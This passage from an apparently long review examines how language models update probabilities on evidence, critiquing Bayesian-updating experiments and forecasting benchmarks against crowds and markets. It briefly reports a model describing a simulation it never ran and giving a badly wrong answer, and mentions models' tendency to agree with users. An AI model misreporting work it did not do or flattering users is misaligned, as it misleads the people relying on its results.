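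Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, larger and more advanced models tended to answer more rationally. However, these are famous textbook problems, and the answers may have been in the models' training data.

### Reasoning and calculation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a program that invents proteins with random properties to rule out memorised answers. The prompt contains the prior and the distribution of every property. A model chooses experiments, receives the results and assigns a probability to each protein. Filbry and colleagues tested models that answered immediately and models that wrote out intermediate reasoning steps first.

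In one example, four proteins are equally likely and the model sees a single measurement. It practically rules out two of them and favours a protein called Xylocorein over one called Nebulase by 29 to 1:

| | Xylocorein | Nebulase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 96.7% | 3.3% |

The likelihood ratio is almost the same as for the twelve poker chips, where an answer of 75 percent has an update ratio of about a third. Google's Gemma 4 31B has an update ratio of only 0.17 between these two proteins without reasoning, and 1 with reasoning.

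The example is typical of the larger experiment, which used eight proteins, six available experiments and 40 runs. All five models tested without reasoning were far from the correct probabilities. They ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein than a program that used Bayes' rule both to update and to choose experiments. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the correct probabilities when they used it, however many results they saw, and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning matched the Bayesian program throughout.

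Edwards blamed human conservatism mostly on people's failure to combine pieces of evidence. Modern reasoning models can combine them if the prompt supplies the numbers. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off before the calculation was finished. They also often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words.

Reasoning was not enough in a harder version of ProteinWorld, where no formula gives the answer and a solver has to simulate many random cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need to simulate but could not run code. In one example, it described a simulation it had not run and gave 85 percent to a protein whose correct probability was 26 percent. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it gave zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16 and 26 percent. An answer of zero is particularly damaging because multiplying it by any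 likelihood ratio still gives zero. Once the model could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and its answers were within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct probabilities.

Forecasters also have to decide what evidence to look for, and reasoning may help less with that. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) fits a model of four sources of error to the behaviour of people and language models. It reports that reasoning made the models draw inferences much as people do, but did not fully close the gap between models and people in how they chose what to sample.

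### Poker and the strength of a signal

A model can make large updates and still fail to respond to the evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B what hand its opponent held in two-player poker and compared its 1,084 answers with two calculations. The card-only calculation, which serves as the prior, counts the hands the opponent could hold. The strategy-aware calculation also uses the opponent's actions, since a player who raises is more likely to hold good cards.

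The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17 percent when the correct figure was 66 percent, which Ilanyan and Jain call severe base-rate neglect. But its answers were also closer to the card-only prior than to the strategy-aware probabilities, as if it had given the betting too little weight. The difference in distance was small but too consistent to be due to chance.

These findings are compatible because an update can be large without being in the right direction. The model's updates were three to six times as large as they should have been, but their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model mostly made large updates that had little to do with what the opponent did, and such updates would not bring its answers closer to the correct ones.

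Two reasonable measures would give opposite diagnoses here. The model's updates are on average 3 to 6 times as large as the correct ones, which looks like overreaction. If the model's updates are regressed on the correct ones, the slope equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If that ratio is also 3 to 6, the slope is between 0.18 and 0.36, which looks like conservatism. Running each prompt several times would show how much of the movement is noise.

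Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly the same size however strong the evidence is. This would be an extreme version of a pattern found in experiments on people, who treat weak and strong signals too much alike. But the people in those experiments could generally identify the right direction to update, while Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, barely could. Testing current reasoning models on signals of gradually increasing strength would be a better comparison.

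### Advice and a model's own earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models questions with two options, such as which of two latitudes is right for a city. They then gave the model advice, supposedly from another model, along with that adviser's accuracy, and asked it to answer again. They sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes hid it. This comparison would be impossible with human participants, because people remember what they have just said.

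If an adviser's stated accuracy is 70 percent, its advice has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favour of the option it chooses. A model that starts out 60 percent confident in its answer should become 78 percent confident if the adviser agrees and 39 percent confident if the adviser disagrees. These two changes are the same size in log-odds.

The models, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, departed from this in two ways. They were more confident in their first answer, and less likely to change it, when the prompt included that answer. Including it should have made no difference, because it contained no new information about the city. They also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed. The same model could therefore seem to update too little or too much, depending on what the prompt contained.

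A researcher who shows a forecaster its previous forecast along with today's news may measure anchoring as well as the response to the news. Running the same prompt without the old forecast would separate the two. Advice from the user raises another problem, because models tend to agree with users. *BASIL* (2025) studies this tendency by asking a model for its prior and comparing its later answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from that prior.

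### Using the model's own likelihood ratios

In experiments with coins, proteins or advisers of known accuracy, researchers know the likelihood ratio of the evidence. When they don't know it, they can ask the model to estimate it and check whether the model's update matches that estimate. This tests whether the model is consistent with itself, but a consistent model can still update by the wrong amount if its estimate is wrong.

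Filbry and colleagues computed the correct probabilities for Twenty Questions, the game in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model judges how probable each answer would be for each candidate animal. Multiplying those judgements gives the probabilities it should hold after several questions. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities were soon far from the ones their own judgements implied. With reasoning, all three models tested improved greatly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

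The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* applies the idea to a much larger set of examples. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculate it from the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text. In one example, the evidence is that someone prefers reading "social observers", and the question is whether their favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The calculation has four steps:

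1. Measure how probable each name is after "My favourite author is". The log of the ratio between them is the prior log-odds.
2. Insert each name in turn, and measure how probable the phrase "social observers" is after "I prefer reading". The log of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the expected update.
3. Put the evidence first, and measure how probable each name is now. The change in log-odds since the first step is the observed update.
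4. Repeat this for many pairs of names and pieces of evidence, and calculate the correlation between expected and observed updates.

Suppose Austen starts out half as probable as Shakespeare, and the phrase is four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The odds on Austen should rise from 1:2 to 2:1. If they rise only to 1:1, the observed update is log 2 and the expected update is log 4, so the update ratio is 0.5.

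The coefficient does not detect this kind of shortfall. If *x* is the expected update and every observed update is *kx*, with *k* above zero, then

$$\operatorname{Corr}(x, kx) = \frac{k\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{SD}(x)\cdot k\operatorname{SD}(x)} = 1.$$

A model that always makes half the correct update gets a perfect score, and so does one that always makes a tenth of it or three times too much. The slope of a regression of observed on expected updates does detect the error, because it equals *k*. Imran and colleagues report both numbers. These are their results for the largest model in each family:

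| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But even the best slope was below 0.5. Scatter explains part of this low slope, because the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of the model's updates to that of the expected updates. For the Qwen model, that ratio is 0.48 divided by 0.74, or about 0.65. Its updates were therefore smaller than the expected ones as well as imperfectly correlated with them.

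The expected updates may be too large. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence was an improbable piece of text. The probability of a long sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so many small differences in how well the wording fits each hypothesis can compound into an extreme likelihood ratio. A model might be right to discount such a ratio. The models were also small, and none had been trained to follow instructions.

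Imran and colleagues also tried measuring the average squared difference between expected and observed updates, which would penalise updates of the wrong size. They rejected it because a constant forecaster, here a model that gives every piece of text the same probability, gets a perfect score, since its expected and observed updates are both zero. A correlation avoids rewarding such a model, because it is undefined when nothing varies, but it ignores the size of the updates. Reporting the slope alongside the correlation solves both problems.

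A model's stated probabilities may also leave out information that it has processed. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play games with hidden information, such as a variant of poker. They trained simple statistical tools to estimate the hidden facts from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, these estimates were more accurate than the models' stated answers. But the estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest observations, and their updates moved further from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

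### The information processing gap

A different measure of self-consistency comes from work by Arnold Zellner in 1988. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) explains that Zellner treated updating as a process that turns input information, the prior and the likelihood, into output information. The best process neither loses information nor adds any that was not there. Suppose a model ends up with probabilities *q*(*h*) for the hypotheses *h* after seeing evidence *E*. Averaging over *q*, the output information minus the input information is

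$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(h) + \log P(E)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(h) + \log P(E\mid h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(h)}{P(h\mid E)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if the model's answer equals the one Bayes' rule gives.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, apply this idea to language models and call the deviation from Bayes' rule the *information processing gap*. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team asks the model for its own prior and likelihoods over four hypotheses, multiplies these to get the reference answer, and measures how far the model's answer is from it.

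In the merger example, suppose the model supplies the prior of 10 percent and the likelihood ratio of 9, so its answer should be 50 percent. The gap is 0.13 whether it answers 25 percent or 75 percent, so the gap measures how wrong an update is but not whether it was too small or too large. A model that stays at 10 percent has a gap of 0.37. But if that model instead says the report is equally likely either way, its gap is zero, because its own likelihood ratio then implies no update.

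Chen and colleagues tested several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities must be wrong.

In the merger example, the correct answer may be only 21 percent if the newspaper often prints baseless rumours, even though the model's estimate of the likelihood ratio is 9. An answer of 25 percent would be inconsistent with that ratio but almost right, and forcing the model to follow Bayes' rule would move it to 50 percent. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that Zellner's measure reflects agreement with the prior and the likelihood, not closeness to the truth. The size of the gap therefore does not show whether the update was good or whether the model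 should have moved further.

Asking for the prior, the likelihoods and the final answer in separate chats can also create inconsistencies. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. In separate chats, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule they tested. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10 percent of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. A researcher who uses separate chats may therefore find a gap that would mostly disappear in a single chat.

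### From urns to news

The experiments with reasoning models suggest that poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain why a forecaster underreacts to news. A model that can calculate the probabilities of fictional proteins can also multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 9. If it underreacts to a newspaper report about a merger, it may have underestimated the likelihood ratio, given the newspaper's report too little weight because of its source, stayed too close to an earlier forecast, or never attempted the calculation. ProteinWorld cannot distinguish these possibilities because its prompts supply every distribution and instruct the model to use them.

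Experiments with evidence in ordinary language show that models can even update in the wrong direction. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o factual questions, sometimes with a passage of evidence, and recorded the models' stated confidence in their answers. The correct confidence could not be calculated, but a passage that supports the right answer should generally raise confidence, and an irrelevant passage should not change it. On science questions, supporting passages raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 92.5 to 98.6 percent. Irrelevant passages lowered it to 86.1 percent, slightly below the 87.5 percent the model reported after reading passages that contradicted the right answer. Both models did distinguish stronger evidence from weaker, reporting higher confidence when the evidence was more credible or more detailed.

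These models are old, and a current one may ignore irrelevant text. But if any added text lowers a model's confidence, comparing its forecasts with and without an article will mix the effect of the news with the effect of the extra words. Researchers can measure the second effect with a placebo article.

News reports also differ from urn draws in that they often repeat each other. The experimenter puts each chip back, so the draws are independent and their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose three newspapers report the merger talks, but two of them copied the first. The correct probability is still 50 percent. A forecaster that treats the reports as independent multiplies its odds by 9 three times and reaches almost 99 percent. A forecaster that handles chips perfectly could therefore overreact badly to news, and one that seems conservative could be correctly allowing for repetition. Any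 reference update for news has to do the same.

One design from studies of people can also be used with language models. Kahneman and Tversky changed the prior and kept the personality sketch the same, so they did not need to know the sketch's likelihood ratio. A researcher could do this with an invented company, telling a model in one prompt that 10 percent of such companies merge within a year and in another that 50 percent do, and adding the same article to both. The model's odds of a merger should differ by a factor of 9 between the two prompts, however strong the article is. If the model answers 40 and 60 percent, its odds differ by a factor of only 2.25, and its weight on the prior is log 2.25 divided by log 9, or 0.37.

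The design works only if the article is equally strong evidence in both prompts, which may not be true if merger rumours are more common in industries with more mergers. The design also measures only how much weight the model gives the prior. To find out whether the model gave the article too little weight, a researcher still needs an outside judgement of how far the forecast should have moved.

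## Revisions after real news, compared with human crowds and markets

When news arrives, forecasters on a public website revise their estimates and traders on a prediction market move the price. Either change can serve as a benchmark for a model's update, provided the crowd and the model responded to the same evidence and the crowd moved by the right amount.

### EvolveCast

EvolveCast is the benchmark in which Yuan and colleagues compared small open models with the users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a continuously updated community forecast. They used yes-or-no questions that opened after October 2023 and had attracted at least 100 forecasts. To find out when relevant news had arrived, they looked at the comments under each question:

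1. They treated each new comment as a sign that something had happened, ignoring bots and comments of fewer than 20 characters.
2. They searched Google for articles from the week before the comment, using the question as the query, and collected up to 100.
3. They chose the article closest in meaning to the comment and kept its title and headline.

This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Only 203 questions were used, about eight pairs each, so the pairs are far from independent.

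Each model answered every question twice, first given the question's opening date and no news, then given the article's date, title and headline. It answered with a rating from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), which Yuan and colleagues converted to a probability. The model's update Δ*p* is the difference between its two probabilities, and the reference update Δ*h* is the change in the crowd's forecast between the same two dates.

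They measured direction by the share of pairs in which the two changes have the same sign:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\Delta p_i)=\operatorname{sign}(\Delta h_i)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Changes below a minimal threshold count as zero, so every update is "up", "down" or "still". The measure for size is the mean squared error, the average of (Δ*p* − Δ*h*)². If the crowd rises by 15 points and the model by 5, the squared error for that pair is 0.01.

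A second measure of size divides each change by the average of the old and new probabilities. A rise from 10 to 20 percent then counts as 0.67 and a rise from 80 to 90 percent as 0.12, although the two are equal in log-odds. The measure therefore depends heavily on whether the question's wording makes yes or no the likely answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested three reasoning models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three counterparts without the reasoning training:

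| Model | Agreement, one news item | Agreement, all news so far | Agreement, asked only for direction | Mean squared error, one news item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.0258 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.24 | – | – | 0.0262 |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.0232 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | – | – | 0.0256 |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.0237 |
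| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | – | – | 0.0267 |

Agreement was low for every model, though the reasoning training raised it for the two larger ones. Giving the models every news item since the question opened, instead of just the latest, lowered agreement for the two larger reasoning models. Agreement was higher when the task was only to judge whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all.

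Telling the models the crowd's forecast did not help either. Agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.28 for the smallest reasoning model but fell from 0.35 and 0.34 to 0.31 for the other two. A model that repeated the crowd's number at each date would have had much higher agreement.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too conservatively and can judge the direction of news better than they can turn it into a probability. The low agreement is clear, but it is much less clear that it comes from updates that are too small.

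### What a constant forecaster would score

A constant forecaster is "still" on every pair, so its agreement with the crowd equals the share of pairs in which the crowd did not move. Yuan and colleagues do not report its score, but a minimum can be worked out from their other results. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered "up" on 278 of the 1,613 pairs when the crowd had not moved, so a constant forecaster would have scored at least 17 percent.

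The true share is probably much higher. Yuan and colleagues also report *precision*, which is how often a model is right when it gives a particular label. They average it over the three labels according to how common each label is. If a model's answers had nothing to do with the crowd's movements, its precision for each label would equal that label's share of the pairs, and the average would be the sum of the squared shares. Five of the six models had an average precision between 0.44 and 0.48. Suppose that "still" has share *s* and that "up" and "down" split the rest equally. Then

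$$s^2 + 2\left(\frac{1-s}{2}\right)^2 = 0.45$$

gives *s* ≈ 0.61. (The other solution, 0.05, is below the minimum of 17 percent.) If the models did somewhat better than chance, or "up" and "down" were not equally common, the share would be a little lower. The equation alone can't show that "still" is the most common label, but the two larger reasoning models strongly favoured "still" when asked only for a direction, and that is when they agreed with the crowd most often.

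On this rough estimate, a forecaster that never changed its forecast would score between 0.5 and 0.6, higher than every model in the table. That would mean the models did poorly on direction because they changed their forecasts too often. If the crowd's forecast did not change in half of the pairs and a model agreed with the crowd in only 35 percent, the model must have changed its forecast when the crowd did not in at least 15 percent of all pairs. Some of that movement may be noise, but EvolveCast does not measure how much.

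The estimate also casts doubt on whether models judge direction well. Suppose the shares are 60 percent "still" and 20 percent each for "up" and "down". A model that ignored the news and answered at random would score 0.24 if it said "still" 10 percent of the time, 0.36 at 40 percent and 0.48 at 70 percent. These scores cover nearly the whole range in the table. Models may therefore have agreed more with the crowd when they gave only a direction because they said "still" more often, rather than because they understood the news better. Measuring agreement only on pairs in which the crowd moved would distinguish between these explanations.

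The mean squared error does not show that updates were too small either, because it treats a model that moves 10 points too far the same as one that stops 10 points short. A constant forecaster's error would be the average of (Δ*h*)². A model beats that only if

$$2\,\overline{\Delta p\,\Delta h} > \overline{(\Delta p)^2},$$

where the bars are averages over all pairs. Roughly, when the model moves by 10 points, the crowd must on average have moved by more than 5 in the same direction. Regressing the model's changes on the crowd's would say more about underreaction than either score.

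Yuan and colleagues also report that every model was further from the crowd after the news than before it. This doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn, because the same thing would happen to a forecaster that never changed its forecast, if it started out agreeing with the crowd and the crowd then moved.

### Differences between the two scales

The models and the crowd gave their forecasts on different scales, so even a perfect forecaster can look unresponsive when the crowd moves only slightly. A model that rates likelihood from 1 to 10 can move only in steps of about ten points, whereas the crowd can move by one. If a forecaster knew the crowd's exact probability but had to round it to the nearest ten, its forecast would change only about three times in ten when the crowd moved by three points. The rest of the time, EvolveCast would mark it as having missed the direction.

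Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probability *P* before comparing it with the model's, using

$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ln P - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}.$$

The rescaling leaves a crowd forecast of 50 percent unchanged but turns 90 percent into 70 and 100 percent into 73. If the crowd and a model both go from 50 to 90 percent, the crowd's update counts as 20 points and the model's as 40, so the model seems to overreact. A fall in the crowd's forecast from 50 to 10 percent still counts as about 41 points. The rescaling therefore hides underreaction instead of creating it for rises above 50 percent.

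EvolveCast describes *P* as the crowd's probability for the correct outcome. Taken literally, this would count the crowd's growing confidence in "no" as a rise on every question that resolved no. The model's probability of "yes" should fall on those questions, so EvolveCast would mark a model that agreed perfectly with the crowd as moving the wrong way.

They also ran the test with confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities instead of its ratings, and the results were slightly worse, with agreement between 0.21 and 0.34. This measure averages the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, whichever answer it gives, so a model that switched from a confident "yes" to an equally confident "no" would appear not to have updated.

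### What the crowd knew and the model did not

EvolveCast measures the crowd's update from the question's opening to the article's date, but in the main test the model receives only a single title and headline. Suppose a question about a merger opens in January with the crowd at 10 percent, and the crowd rises to 50 percent in March after a report of talks. In May, a user comments on a minor article about one of the companies. EvolveCast would compare the model's response to the May headline with the crowd's entire rise since January, so even a perfect Bayesian that had seen only the headline would appear to update far too little.

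Giving the models all the news so far should reduce this problem, so the fact that it didn't help is some evidence against them. But they still saw only headlines of articles that matched comments, while the crowd could read whole articles, follow links in the comments and use information that never appeared in a search. Yuan and colleagues checked 20 pairs by hand and found that 90 percent of the articles were relevant and newer than the question, but this doesn't show that the articles were the reason the crowd moved.

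The two prompts also differ in their dates. If the merger has to happen by the end of the year, six months without an announcement should lower its probability, regardless of the latest headline. A third prompt with the later date and no headline would separate the effect of the news from the effect of time. Experiments that insert an article into an otherwise unchanged prompt isolate the effect of the news in the same way.

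Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes. Yuan and colleagues chose questions posted after October 2023 because they did not know exactly when the models' training data ended. They argue that comparing a model with itself largely cancels out the effect of any leaked outcomes. But if a model learned a question's outcome in training, new evidence should not change its forecast, so leakage could look exactly like conservatism.

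EvolveCast gives good evidence that these small models revise their forecasts very differently from a human crowd, but only weak evidence that they revise too little. It gives almost no evidence about current models, which are far more capable than any of the six tested.

### Are models more hesitant than markets?

Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compares stronger models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Each model receives the same news, collected by an OpenAI model with web access, along with the latest market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* plots the models' probabilities against the market's for a sample of 100 events and concludes that news sources make models more conservative than markets.

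Meta's Llama 4 Scout made the most cautious forecasts, rarely giving an extreme probability even when the market price implied near certainty. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes forecast slightly above the market at prices between 50 and 60 percent, but its forecasts fell below the market at high prices.

The comparison includes only contracts that resolved yes. On those contracts a higher probability always scores better, so a cautious forecast scores worse even when the caution is justified. Suppose 100 contracts each trade at 95 percent and 85 of them pay out, while a model gives each of them 85 percent. The model's forecast matches the payout rate, and its Brier score over all 100 contracts is better than the market's, 0.128 against 0.138. On only the 85 contracts that paid out, however, the model's score is much worse, 0.023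 against 0.003.

Selecting only the winners also makes a forecaster with less information seem too cautious. Suppose the market correctly gives 90 percent to 50 contracts and 10 percent to another 50, while a model that can't tell them apart gives 50 percent to all. Both are calibrated. Fifty contracts pay out, 45 from the first group and 5 from the second, and the market's average probability for these winners is 82 percent, against the model's 50. The model lacks information, and pushing its forecasts away from 50 percent would not supply it. Models in Prophet Arena could see the market price, which narrows this gap, but their forecasts still depended on how much weight they gave it.

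A fairer test would include every contract and check how often the events happen at each level of a model's probability. If contracts that a model puts at 85 percent pay out 95 percent of the time, the model is hedging, a fault that some forecasting systems correct by pushing the final probability outwards. Prophet Arena's results for all 1,367 events are mixed on this point:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
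|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market | 0.187 | 0.069 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market, so at least some of their hesitation may have been justified. But the calibration error does not show the direction of a forecaster's mistakes. Llama 4 Scout was clearly less accurate than the market and may well have hedged too much. The difference between GPT-5 and the market is within the margin of error.

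These figures don't measure updates, but the benchmark collects the data needed to do so. It schedules each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the close of the event, so a model might forecast 16, 8, 4 and 2 days before the end. A researcher could compare the model's revision between two of these dates with the market's. But each prompt includes the market price. A fair test of updating has to leave it out, because a model that ignored the news and copied the price would match the market's revisions perfectly.

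According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, its benchmark ForecastBench gives the current market forecast to models in its "Tournament" category and withholds it from those in its "Baseline" category.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) also withheld the market price. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close, with and without web search. Each model's score is 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's, so a positive number means the model did better. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.17 just after opening and −0.83 just before close, when its Brier score was 83 percent higher than the market's. By then, all ten models were at least 73 percent worse than the market.

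We would expect this pattern from forecasters that update too slowly, but it has other possible causes. The models may not have found the latest news. Markets also become very accurate near the close, so a small absolute difference produces a large negative score. For example, if the market's Brier score is 0.02, a model with a Brier score of 0.037 gets a score of −0.83.

The comparison with and without search shows that the models changed their forecasts when given new information. Search improved their scores by an average of 0.06 just after opening and 1.18 just before close. Brier scores are smaller near the close, which exaggerates that growth, but every model benefited from late news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a similar pattern over time, with several leading models ahead of the market long before an event and behind it in the last hours.

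### When the model sees the consensus

Putting the reference forecast in the prompt can also change how a model uses the evidence. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this with company earnings in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. They gave 13 models management's discussion of results from an American company's quarterly report and asked for the next quarter's earnings per share. The full prompt also included financial data and professional analysts' average forecast.

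In one version, the model gave its own forecast. In the other, it gave an adjustment to the analysts' average, with instructions to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the report provided strong evidence. The second version drew forecasts towards the analysts', raising the share between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts from 41 to 60 percent. The average absolute error against the company's reported earnings also rose, by 10.8.

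The experiment doesn't isolate harmful anchoring, though the result looks like it. Both versions showed the models the consensus, but only the second told them to start there and move little, so forecasts close to the consensus may just mean that the models followed instructions. A researcher could measure anchoring by asking for the forecast in the same format with and without the consensus.

The increase in error is also suspiciously large. The prompt limited adjustments to 3 in either direction, so an adjusted forecast could be at most 3 further from the reported earnings than the consensus was. For the average error to rise by 10.8, the consensus must have been wrong by at least 7.8 on average. Since a typical company earns a few dollars per share or less in a quarter, a small number of extreme values in the consensus data probably caused most of the increase. The limit kept adjusted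 forecasts within 3 of those values, which a model making its own forecast could ignore.

Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to extreme values, and they show a smaller effect. When models started from the consensus, they beat the median analyst 1.2 percentage points more often, which could easily be chance, and beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often. That makes sense if staying near the average prevents unusually accurate forecasts as well as unusually bad ones.

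A number in the prompt can also improve forecasts. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used language models to estimate how volatile markets would be after European Central Bank press conferences, based on how much the models' answers disagreed. Adding past values to the prompt made the estimated level of volatility much more accurate. The models identified the same press conferences as causing high or low uncertainty with or without the past values. The added values seem to have corrected the scale of the estimates without changing which evidence the models responded to.

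### Whether the crowd itself moved correctly

A crowd or market is a useful reference because it combines information from many people and reacts to real news, taking into account how reliable the news is and how much of it repeats earlier reports. Yuan and colleagues also prefer the crowd to the eventual outcome because an overconfident guess can score well by luck. That is a good reason not to judge a single update by its outcome, but a proper scoring rule averaged over many questions does not reward overconfidence.

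The evidence that the Metaculus crowd is reliable is weaker than they suggest. In the five-year record they cite, about half of the observed frequencies fell inside a 90 percent interval around perfect calibration, but about nine in ten should have if the crowd were perfectly calibrated. The deviations may be small in practice, but the figure is not evidence of near-perfect calibration. Calibration also doesn't show that the crowd revises its forecasts by the right amount.

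Markets have a financial incentive to respond quickly, but they can still underreact. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, studied this in 1,438 professional basketball games on Kalshi. Basketball is convenient because every score and foul is public and has an exact time. From the price before the game and the state of play, they estimated each team's probability of winning minute by minute. They then regressed the change in price on the change in this benchmark:

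$$\Delta \text{price} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \text{benchmark} + \text{controls} + \text{error}.$$

A market that updates fully has β = 1. The estimated β was about 0.64, so when the benchmark rose by 10 points in a minute, the price rose by about 6.4 points. Mistakes in the benchmark or in the timing of events could also push β below 1. But the part of the benchmark's move that the price had not yet matched predicted further price changes over the next several minutes, even after allowing for later events in the game, which suggests that much of the delay was real.

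The delay would distort any comparison between the market and a model over the same minute. A model that correctly moved by 10 points would appear to overreact, because its update would be 1.56 times the market's, while a model that moved by only 6.4 points would appear perfect.

Waiting until the market has caught up would fix this, but a longer wait also lets in other news. EvolveCast runs that risk because it measures from the opening of a question to the latest article. The best period is long enough for the market to absorb the news and short enough that little else happens. It will be longer in markets with few traders. Angelini and De Angelis found that prices absorbed striking events such as three-point shots and lead changes relatively quickly when trading was easy, but underreacted much more when it was not.

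A market price is also a better reference when the question is closer to settled. Lee and colleagues looked at 303 forecasts in which Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market price by more than 20 points. When the price was within 10 points of 50 percent, Claude's forecast was on the correct side of the price 81 percent of the time. When the price was above 90 or below 10 percent, that fell to 20 percent. These groups contained just 68 and 81 forecasts, but they suggest that a large gap is usually the model's error when the price is near 0 or 100 percent, and often is not when the price is near 50 percent.

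Language-model forecasts can add information even to prices from heavily traded markets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined a language-model system's forecasts with such prices, choosing the weights that best predicted outcomes. On its own, the system was less accurate than the market, but the best combination gave it about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either. On questions from ForecastBench, where the system did better than the market, adding the market price did not improve accuracy.

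*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) also combines models with markets and crowds and finds that the model's corrections shrink as more people take part. A large crowd is therefore a better reference than a small one, but a good model's forecast may sometimes be correct when it differs from either.

Once questions have resolved, researchers can use the outcomes to correct for errors in the crowd's own revisions. If the crowd moves a fraction *c* of the warranted distance, measured in percentage points, and the model moves *r* times as far as the crowd, the model moves *r* × *c* of the warranted distance. The professional inflation forecasters studied by Coibion and Gorodnichenko moved about 45 percent of that distance. A model that matched their average revision would seem to have an update ratio of 1, even though it had made less than half the revision that the evidence warranted.

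## Evidence inserted into or removed from the prompt

An experimenter who adds one article to a prompt, or deletes one, and changes nothing else can attribute any systematic change in the forecast to that article. This is hard to do with human crowds because they respond to everything that happens. The experimenter can also choose how strong the evidence is instead of waiting for suitable news.

### The design

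Suppose a model gives the merger a 10 percent chance. The experimenter asks the same question repeatedly, with the same date, and each time adds a different article or none. The table shows the correct forecast in each case, next to the forecasts of a conservative forecaster (*b* = 0.5) and one that neglects base rates (*a* = 0.5).

| Added to the prompt | Likelihood ratio | Correct | *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.5 |
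|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, run twice | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Placebo article | 1 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mild evidence for | 3 | 25% | 16% | 50% |
| Strong evidence for | 9 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Mild evidence against | 1/3 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 10% |
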